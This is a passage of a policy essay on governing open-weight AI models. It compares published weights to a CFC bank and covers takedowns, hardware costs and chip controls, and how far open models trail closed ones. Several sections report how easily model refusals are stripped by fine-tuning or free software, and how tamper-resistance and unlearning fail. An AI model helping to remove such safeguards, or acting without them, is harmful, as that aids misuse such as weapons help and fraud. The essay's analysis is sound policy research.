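Researchers are working on ways to trace this traffic. They can compare two sets of weights to judge whether one descends from the other, and they have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone. A developer can also plant a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the weights or a peculiar response that identifies the model later. Casper and colleagues discuss these methods mainly as ways to study the spread of models and enforce licences. A determined person can remove a watermark, and comparing weights requires access to both sets. The monitoring stations at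 Gosan and Hateruma could detect secret CFC-11 production because producers and users unavoidably released gas, but a person who runs a model at home releases nothing similar for anyone to detect.

### What happens when a site removes a model

The hosting sites Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model that breaks their rules. New users then cannot find it with an ordinary search, and old links stop working. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but add that a motivated person can still get the model if anyone has saved a copy or posted it elsewhere.

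The scale of reposting is clearest for models whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese, used an AI model to sort the results, and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held an original uncensored model, 8,164 held compressed copies of one, and the rest held merged models and datasets. If a moderator deleted an original, an average of more than two compressed copies would remain on the same site, and these are typically easier to run than the original. The study also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that included an uncensored model, recommended one or used one by default.

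These repositories make up less than half a percent of the total Wu and colleagues counted in February, so in principle a site could look for them. Casper and colleagues explain that this is difficult because sites struggle to recognise models that violate their rules, and because testing thousands of models of different designs is expensive, especially if the tester has to check what each would do after further alteration. Sites also differ in what they want to remove. GitHub told the Financial Times that it does not ban source code merely because someone could use it to develop malware, since such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

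Removing a published model from download sites still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, recommends in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that downloads of a dangerous model be halted to slow its spread. It also suggests publishing a safer replacement so that fewer people look for the original. How much either step achieves depends on timing. A site that acts within an hour of release may catch a model before many people have it, but after a month thousands of people will already have had access to it.

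### Published weights compared with a CFC bank

Published weights, like the CFC bank, remain after any change in the rules, but using the weights does not deplete them, and copying them costs almost nothing.

The damage from a CFC bank is roughly proportional to the amount of gas that escapes, so a country that collects and destroys half its bank prevents about half the damage. Deleting half the copies of a model prevents very little, because people can replace them from the other half. Suppose 1,000 people hold a model and each is independently 99% likely to obey an order to delete it. The chance that every copy disappears is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten people would keep the model, and any of them could post it again. Deleting the other copies would still make the model much harder for a casual user to find, which is the same limited benefit as removing it from a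 website.

A published model does lose value compared with newer ones. Few people want an old model for ordinary work once a better one is free to download, and the UK AI Security Institute's advice to replace a withdrawn model relies on this. But an old model's usefulness for harm may not fall at the same rate. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities becomes less dangerous as programmers fix the flaws it can find, but a model's help with culturing a pathogen stays just as useful after a better model comes out.

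For each kind of misuse, the danger from the stock therefore depends mostly on the most capable model in it, and much less on the number of models or copies. A complete halt to new releases would prevent a new model from raising this maximum but would not lower it, whereas the CFC bank began to shrink once production stopped. The maximum could even rise without any new release. Casper and colleagues point out that a small amount of fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, has sometimes raised performance well above what its developer advertised.

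Model weights do no harm until somebody runs them, whereas CFCs in an old refrigerator tend to leak whether or not anybody uses it. Laws against fraud, hacking and weapons still apply to whoever runs the model, but they punish the offender after the harm is done, which helps little if the harm is an epidemic.

### How easily safeguards come off

Under Premise 2, a developer also cannot keep published weights safe. Training a model to refuse usually leaves its knowledge intact, so a model that refuses to discuss a poison may still contain a good deal of information about it.

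*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (Irish Times, 2026) reports a May 2026 test by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, of how easily refusals can be removed. The Financial Times used free software to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original would not discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave answers about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 himself within 90 minutes of its release.

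Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own rigorously before release. Meta did not comment, but a person close to the company said it does not publish models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Assessing a model before release is relevant because losing its refusals matters less if it knows little that is dangerous. The tests showed that the altered models would answer, but not that the answers were correct or gave anyone more help than a library.

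Removing safeguards was already cheap before 2026. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Michigan Public reports that removal used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible. In February 2026, before the newspaper's tests, Bengio and colleagues thought that many users would lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and worried chiefly about highly motivated people. Their view about skill quickly became outdated.

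Better-protected models have also been altered. In August 2026 the University of Waterloo announced the results of TamperBench, a standard set of attacks that its researchers had built with FAR.AI, a non-profit security group. The researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and altered all of them despite their safeguards. One of the researchers says in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee the safety of a model that anyone can modify.

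### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals does not reveal information the model never learned, so several groups have tried filtering the training data. Before training, software scans the text and discards documents on topics such as biological threats. The developer then trains the model as usual on what is left.

In the best-known result, the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective as defences added after training when an attacker used fine-tuning to restore the dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. The Institute reports no significant loss of the model's other abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus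 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what safety researchers should work on, cites this result in its case for curating training data.

The tenfold figure is relative to weak defences. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), an attacker may be able to complete them in minutes for tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training material, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. A novice who wants help with biology because they don't understand it could find it harder to assemble a good collection of dangerous texts than to run the fine-tuning.

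How well filtering works also seems to depend on what the developer removes. It has worked when developers removed text on whole areas of science. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics, and for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can pick up from almost any training data. Computer security is hard to filter because defending a system takes largely the same knowledge as attacking it. It isn't clear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much stricter filters. OpenAI filtered some of the data for gpt-oss, but its researchers found the filtering ineffective. The details of a filter evidently matter, and developers publish few of them.

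In the study that reported the tenfold result, the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. People now routinely connect models to search tools, so removing knowledge from the weights protects less than it would if the model worked alone. Models that already know a subject may get more out of such sources, as human experts usually do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different objection, telling the Financial Times that a model that knows nothing of a danger may fail to notice when someone is using it for malicious purposes.

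### Training a model to resist alteration

Another approach is to try to make dangerous knowledge inaccessible after the model has learned it. In unlearning, the developer trains the finished model to lose a particular body of knowledge. In another method, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less.

Developers of these defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but outside testers get much worse results. Casper and colleagues say that the best resistance independent attackers have confirmed is several hundred steps, and that leading unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens. This may be partly because developers train against a narrow range of attacks and then test against similar ones. A defence that holds up for longer usually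 reduces the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes the model less attractive to its intended users.

Casper and colleagues doubt that any such method can be absolute. With enough data and fine-tuning, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack more tedious and expensive. Current defences don't do this to any great extent. They could improve, perhaps if developers built resistance in from the start of training instead of adding it at the end, but a government deciding about a release today cannot count on that.

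### Testing an altered version before release

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss in August 2025. Since it could not prevent people from altering the model, it tried to find out before release how dangerous an altered version could be. Its researchers fine-tuned the model for dangerous capabilities, as an attacker would, and measured the result. Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that the altered versions did not reach the level its safety policy classes as high capability. The company then published the weights.

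The detailed results were more worrying than that summary suggests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, on which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as gpt-oss. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological capability beyond what was already available.

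The scores of the other open-weight models matter for judging marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a malicious user could get nearly the same help from a model already in circulation, publishing gpt-oss changed little. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it can go wrong over many releases, because each developer compares its model with the last one published, finds a small difference and publishes, and the small differences add up. Bengio and colleagues warn of this. The problem is worse because a release cannot be undone, so every published model permanently becomes part of the baseline for the next decision.

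The results of such a test also depend on the testers' skill and persistence. OpenAI had good reason to test thoroughly and more expertise than most attackers, but it could try only the techniques of mid-2025, on one model at a time. Anyone can attack the same weights with the techniques of 2027. Fine-tuning is also only one way to alter a model. A reassuring result does not prove that a model is harmless. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

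Even so, this is the most useful of the three measures for someone deciding whether to publish, because it tests the model that attackers will have. The UK AI Security Institute names data filtering and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques available. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version before release, and there is still no standard procedure for doing so.

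A developer can learn more by publishing in stages. It might first offer the model as a hosted service and let customers fine-tune it there, so that the developer can monitor what they try and what the altered versions can do. If something alarming turns up, the developer can withdraw the model in an afternoon, as Anthropic did, and never publish the weights. This works only if the developer is prepared to cancel a release that its customers and competitors expect.

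## The hardware needed to run a published model

To run a model, a computer has to load its weights into memory and calculate with them. According to Premise 3, people can do this without any facility that a government could close. That is true for a single copy, even of a very large model, but much less true for thousands of copies running at once. Running one copy of the largest models takes a machine that costs as much as a house.

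### The smallest machine that holds Kimi K3

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is another name for weights. Most of them belong to groups called experts, and for each token (a word or word fragment) the model uses only 16 experts out of 896. One token therefore involves about 104 billion weights, less than 4% of the total. But the next token may call on different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them at hand. The memory this takes is easy to work out:

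$$\text{memory} = \text{number of weights} \times \text{bytes per weight}$$

At two bytes per weight, a common precision for large models, K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot published it at half a byte per weight, which would fill 1.4 terabytes. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, lists a format with four bits (half a byte) per weight and explains that Moonshot used this precision in the later stages of training. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured the actual files at 1.56 terabytes in its guide *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). They are slightly larger than calculated because the format adds a scaling factor for each block of weights and some parts of the model take up more space.

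Manufacturers sell Nvidia's B300 chip in servers of eight, with about 2,100 gigabytes of memory in total. K3's weights fill the equivalent of six chips' memory. The rest holds intermediate results for each conversation, which take up more space as the conversation gets longer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by vLLM, a project that makes a free program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one such server. At two bytes per weight, K3 would have needed at least three servers.

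| Chip | Chips needed for one copy of K3 | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | about $87 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | about $152 |
| Nvidia H100 (older) | 32 | $64 |

The first two prices are based on market rates for 28 November 2026 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The third is what Hyperstack charged in July for spare capacity, which it can take back when other customers want it.

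Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s, although 20, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the weights. The software divides every layer of the model equally among the chips, and K3's dimensions only allow it to use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Sixteen would not have enough memory. Hyperstack spread the 32 chips over four servers joined by ordinary Ethernet, without the special high-speed links common in AI data centres, and the model was ready for questions eleven minutes after launch. A weekend on this cluster would cost about $3,100.

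The hardware is also available to buy. The British retailer Scan lists a B300 server, the *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System*, at £539,999.99, with free collection from its shop in Bolton but no delivery date yet. *Pyramid AI-Server HGX B300 mit acht Blackwell-Ultra-GPUs* (2026) describes a similar German machine that is air-cooled and takes up ten units of a standard rack, or about 45 centimetres of height. Someone trying to find one private copy of K3 would therefore be looking for something the size of a large suitcase, rather than a CFC plant.

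### One copy and thousands of agents

Such a machine is poor value for a single user. In vLLM's tests on 16 GB300 chips, which are closely related to the B300, K3 produced up to 370 tokens a second for one person, or 32 million tokens a day at that rate. Moonshot charges about $480 for that much output, plus a charge for input, at the price in its launch announcement, Kimi (2026). Renting 16 B300s for the day costs nearly $4,200.

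A hosted service is cheaper because it can serve many customers at once. The chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and they can use the same fetched weights for many requests. QuantTrio's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed version of the model, generates 57 tokens a second for one user but more than 800 in total for 64 simultaneous users. Each user waits longer, but the machine produces about fifteen times as many tokens per second. Thunder Compute, another rental company, calls a hosted service the only option for most teams. Someone with a reason to avoid being watched may still think privacy is worth the extra money.

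Serving the public takes much more hardware. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips working together, and NVIDIA publishes set-ups for K3 that use between 16 and 48. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked computing power.

The same goes for anyone who wants to run agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) in large numbers. Hyperstack's 32 chips could handle at most 49 requests at a time. At that rate, running 10,000 agents at once would take about 6,600 H100s and cost $13,000 an hour. An operator with newer chips and better-tuned software would need far fewer, but probably still hundreds, and that many chips are hard to hide.

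Some harms require running only one copy of a model. A person who wants help growing a pathogen can use only a few hundred pages of good answers before laboratory skill and materials become the limit. Someone trying to break into one company's network could leave a single agent working on it for weeks. Even large-scale fraud by text message needs little hardware, since a machine that produces 24 tokens a second can write about 10,000 short messages a day.

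Other harms would require many machines. Examples include making thousands of simultaneous phone calls with synthetic voices and probing thousands of networks in depth at the same time. Automating AI research would also take a lot of hardware, because the agents would need it to run experiments as well as to think.

### Whether heavier use of inference makes weights less valuable

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that published weights might come to matter less. He started from the finding that a model often gives better answers if it uses more computation on each one, for example by reasoning at length first. If developers came to rely on this for most of their progress, the cost of AI would shift from training, which the developer pays for once, to inference, which somebody pays for each time the model is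 used.

Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training but not the cost of inference. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task as its predecessor, someone with a fixed number of chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks with it. A copy of the weights is then worth less to anyone without many chips.

Ord gives a rule of thumb for the trade between the two. If $T$ is the increase in training computation and $I$ the increase in inference computation, both in powers of ten, then

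$$\text{effective increase} = T + 0.7\,I.$$

So 100 times as much inference ($I = 2$) improves a model about as much as $10^{1.4}$, or 25 times, as much training would.

In October 2025, Ord (2025) weakened the claim in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, saying that open weights would become only "somewhat" less important, with an exception. Someone who wants only a few answers, such as information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, can afford to spend 100 times the usual amount on each. Inference scaling would then allow more published models to reach a dangerous level, making open weights more important for this kind of misuse.

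The replies mostly concern how large and how lasting the effect is. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, finds that extra inference has diminishing returns and stops helping after a certain point. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training takes about 25 times as much inference, which is almost exactly Ord's exchange rate. But models with more training did better at every level of inference, so new weights are still valuable, and running an old published model for longer can't turn it into a new one.

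In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that much of the rise in inference costs comes from models taking on larger tasks. A model that uses 50 times as many tokens because it is doing a week's work instead of an hour's has not become less cost-effective for whoever holds the weights.

The cost of a given level of ability also falls over time, very roughly by five to ten times a year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord. In one of its examples, an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and by December a newer model needed only 5 million. The newer model's price per token was higher, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost still fell to about a third in eight months, or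 by about five times a year.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend has weaknesses. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on standard tests than in real work, and below some size a model may be too small for difficult tasks. Chip rental prices also do not fall steadily. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips and sellers changed in between. The savings come largely from better models and software, so a person who kept an old model file would miss many of them, but with open-weight models that person can download the newer file too.

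Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to worry less about a stolen or published model immediately giving its holder a large workforce. It doesn't apply to someone who needs only a few good answers. Where high running costs do protect the public, that protection may not last.

### Models that fit on a desk

Most published models are far smaller than K3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 60 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 or in a well-equipped personal computer. The model still nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model of the time on the test of biological laboratory knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights and would take up about 35 gigabytes at the same precision.

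Larger models can also run on desktop computers, without a data centre. In January 2026 the software developer Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on two Apple Mac Studio computers joined by a cable. It produced 24 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Alpha Insights, a personal website that reports the test, judged K2.5 as good at programming as Anthropic's best models at the time, though that is one user's impression after a week.

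A more expensive option is a workstation with 748 gigabytes of memory, which TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop* describes as on sale in September 2026 for about $91,100. Two months later, Leong (2026) reported in *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000* that HP's prices for a comparable machine started at $132,000. Two such workstations have slightly too little memory for K3 as Moonshot published it. They could hold QuantTrio's version, which compresses most of the weights to about 2.5 bits and so needs around 900 gigabytes, though compression this heavy usually reduces accuracy somewhat. On paper, two of the Supermicro machines, at about $180,000 in total, could therefore run a model that in July 2026 needed a server costing three times as much.

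*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that rules that apply above some amount of training computation are suited to developers of the most advanced models, but do little about smaller models that people download, alter and run on consumer hardware.

### Renting from a cloud company

A person without the necessary hardware can rent it from a company, which then controls access to the chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that models that need a lot of inference may push their users towards the cloud, where governments could require providers to identify their customers, as banks must. This applies Ord's argument to policy, because if chips matter more than files, regulators should watch whoever supplies the chips.

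Sarı's index alone tracks 75 companies that rent out GPUs, though a few giants may well own most of the chips. Someone who needs thousands of chips may have to rent from one of the giants, since a small provider might not have that many to spare. But any of the 75 might be able to supply someone who needs only eight, and if one were shut down, its customers would move to another.

A company that hosts K3 as a service handles every request, whereas one that rents out bare machines normally sees only an account, a payment and how heavily the chips are used. Hyperstack's guide tells new customers to create an account and set up billing before they deploy K3, and mentions no other check. A payment card identifies somebody, which helps an investigator after a crime, but the provider learns little from it about what the customer plans to do. A weekend rental of 32 older chips would look like an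 ordinary order from a small company.

Sellers of hardware check somewhat more. Supermicro reviews and verifies orders for its eight-chip B300 servers before shipping them, and Pyramid needs Nvidia's approval before it can deliver one. These checks have not kept the servers out of China, despite an American export ban. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million, five or six times the American price. The ban therefore works like a heavy tax, which would matter a great deal to a company equipping a data centre but much less to a government or a rich criminal group that wanted one server.

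### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want chips to report what software they are running, usually through a method called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip loads a program, it calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. An outsider can then check the signature to confirm which software is running and that the hardware is genuine. A government could require data centres to supply these reports, or require chips to block work that lacks a valid certificate.

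*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, rates several of these methods well for large models that run in a data centre. They are less effective when the work is spread over many machines with different owners. Inference for the largest models used to need tightly connected clusters, which gave it a recognisable pattern, but models that use only a few experts at a time need less communication between chips, so their inference looks more like routine work. K3 is such a model, and the connections can be as modest as the Ethernet in Hyperstack's cluster. When a model runs on a home computer with no network supervising it, the survey finds nothing shared to monitor, which leaves a control in the processor itself as the only fallback.

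Such a control would miss the chips people already own. QuantTrio's software for the compressed K3 supports Nvidia designs going back to 2020, and vLLM also runs the full model on eight chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. A rule would therefore have to cover several manufacturers, and it would take years to have its full effect because old hardware would have to wear out first. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so its fingerprint, so a list of banned models would miss the altered versions that worry people most. A list of permitted models would block those versions, but it would also stop every student and company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose, unless somebody approved each version. Neither list would show what a user asks the model to do.

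Even so, chips are a better target than files in some ways. Nobody can copy a chip for free, chips break down, and an inspector can count them. In these respects, they resemble the old refrigerators that still held CFCs more than published weights do.

### What closing a facility would stop

Serving an open-weight model to millions of people takes hundreds or thousands of chips in one place or under one account. So does running thousands of the most capable agents at once, whether to attack many targets or to speed up AI research. A government that could shut or supervise large data centres could stop both uses. Premise 3 is therefore wrong about them, at least in countries where the government is willing to act.

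It is right about small-scale private use. Closing data centres would not stop someone from asking a 60-gigabyte model about pathogens or having it write fraudulent messages, because the model runs on a personal computer.

Running a single copy of a model the size of K3 falls between these. Most people who want to do so will rent the hardware, so identity checks at rental companies would deter some of them and leave a trail for the police. The checks would have to cover small orders as well as large ones, and customers could still go to a provider in a country without them. Anyone with a few hundred thousand dollars could also avoid them by buying a server. If costs keep falling at anything like the rate Epoch AI describes, desktop computers will within a few years run models with abilities that now require a rented cluster, and cloud companies will no longer be able to prevent their use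 by refusing customers.

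## How far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones

In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on a general measure of ability. In computer security, the gap in October was six to seven months. Premise 4 is that open-weight models are so close to the closed ones that restraining the closed ones achieves little. The gap is short, but whether it is too short to matter depends on what people have to do before open-weight models catch up, and for some tasks having seven months instead of four is decisive.

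### Measuring a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

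By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a month had passed without anyone publishing a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag drops when a strong open-weight model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so figures for the day of release show it at its lowest. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

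The closed model that Ergo matched was Claude Fable 5, which the US government had ordered Anthropic to withhold from foreign nationals in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed it in November, less than five months after Fable 5 came out. If the government had never lifted its order, anyone in the world could still have downloaded a model of greater general ability by then. (The government's worry was about finding software vulnerabilities, though, and a general index is a poor guide to that.)

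A lag measured this way shows how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have reached now. It doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this point about GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already scored 60. If closed models suddenly improve a great deal, the measured lag does not change that day, even though open-weight models may now need much longer to catch up.

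Forecasting the lag is even harder. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin examined the same kind of graph and predicted the day an open-weight model would reach the frontier. Raschka's count of 93 days happens to be from that same day.

### Epoch AI's general index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had trailed the leading closed ones on this index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months for the year so far.

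This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the two calculations differ. For the first, Epoch AI plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. For the second, it calculated, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, how old a closed model that day's best open-weight model could match.

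Both calculations use a loose definition of a match. The index has a margin of error, so Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower. In the first study, DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as level with GPT-4, which had 126. In the second, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times, each time from a random sample of the benchmark results, and counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The six-month figure seems better for estimating when an open-weight model has probably caught up, and the four-month figure for estimating when it might have.

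The gap also varies a good deal around these averages, and a single release by a capable company can change it within weeks. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Raschka's index put the same Llama model 71 days behind. The widest gap in yaroslavvb's figures, 9.8 months, came that December with DeepSeek V3.

### Short tasks and simulated networks

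General indexes cover mathematics, programming, science and much else, but governments tend to worry about a few particular abilities. Of these, testers have measured computer security most carefully. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in this field. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in two ways.

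One test was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight call for someone with at least ten years of it. Each model got five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

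The other test used simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI describes one in detail, "The Last Ones", which has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about as far along as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for this kind of work.

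Besides the skills for each step, a long attack requires a model to keep track of what it has found, notice when an approach is failing, and follow a plan for hours. Open-weight models may be further behind at this than at the individual steps, which would explain the longer lag. But AISI could not tell from the records whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain the effort. AISI also has far fewer networks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

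AISI combines the two tests to estimate a lag of four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so neither test shows what these models could do against a well-defended company.

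In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the upper end of AISI's range, but Epoch AI used its own index and a different model, so the figure doesn't show that open-weight models lost ground over the summer. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, did not express its result for GLM-5.2 in months. It judged the model probably the strongest open-weight one in computer security at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

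### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread is real, because a model that trails by three months at mathematics may trail by more or less at other tasks. Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Its list of research, *Open-weight models*, puts the open-weight ones about seven months behind on that test.

The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmarks are public. Developers can train their models on problems similar to those in a public test, and the answers may end up in the training data by accident. Private tests are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on eight private benchmarks and nine public ones, and finds a gap of about four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its own figure may be too low, one of which is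 that open-weight developers plausibly put more effort into doing well on public benchmarks. If that is right, most of the lags above somewhat understate the gap in real use.

Even two indexes from the same company can give different estimates of the gap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Fable 5.1 and the leading models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53. Raschka used the company's Progress Index instead, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version, and on the Progress Index Kimi was only level with Fable 5.1. The choice of index can therefore determine whether the gap appears to have nearly vanished or to be two months.

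Comparing models over several years is also difficult because nearly all the models of 2023 do badly on a test hard enough for those of 2026, so it can't separate them very well. yaroslavvb uses one such index for every period and acknowledges that its ordering of the early models is unreliable. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead scores models relative to the best result of their own era. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o, which was about seven months old at the time. On yaroslavvb's index, DeepSeek V3 matched only Claude 3 Opus, which gives the record gap of 9.8 months.

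All these measurements compare open-weight models of any size. A person who wants to run one at home has to wait longer for a model that is small enough. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Nearly all the closed models in these comparisons are available to the public. Companies finish models before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. Epoch AI's other reason why its figure may be too low is that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons, and it can't score a model without enough public results. Its data include one example, a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is marked "unreleased" and has no score. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison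 earlier with private models.

The public frontier therefore trails the frontier inside the companies. If an open-weight model is four months behind the public frontier, and a company used the closed model it matches internally for three months before selling it, the open-weight model is seven months behind what that company could do. Nobody outside the companies knows the typical delay before release, so the published lags are best read as minimum estimates of how far open-weight models trail the companies' own best models.

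The right models to compare open-weight models against depend on the purpose. For misuse by the public, they are the released models, because a fraudster can't use a model that OpenAI has kept internal. For a government that wants to oversee what companies do before release, they are the internal models, which put the leading companies further ahead than any index shows. However, a hospital's security staff don't benefit from an internal model unless the company lets them or their suppliers use it.

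### The time that defenders need

AISI argues that the lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before anyone can download an equally capable model without effective safeguards. On this view, a restriction on frontier models can be worthwhile even if it is certain to fail eventually.

The argument can be put in numbers. Let $L$ be the months between defenders getting a new capability and an open-weight model offering it to everyone, and let $P$ be the months that defenders need to prepare. Then

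$$\text{months of exposure} = \max(0,\ P - L).$$

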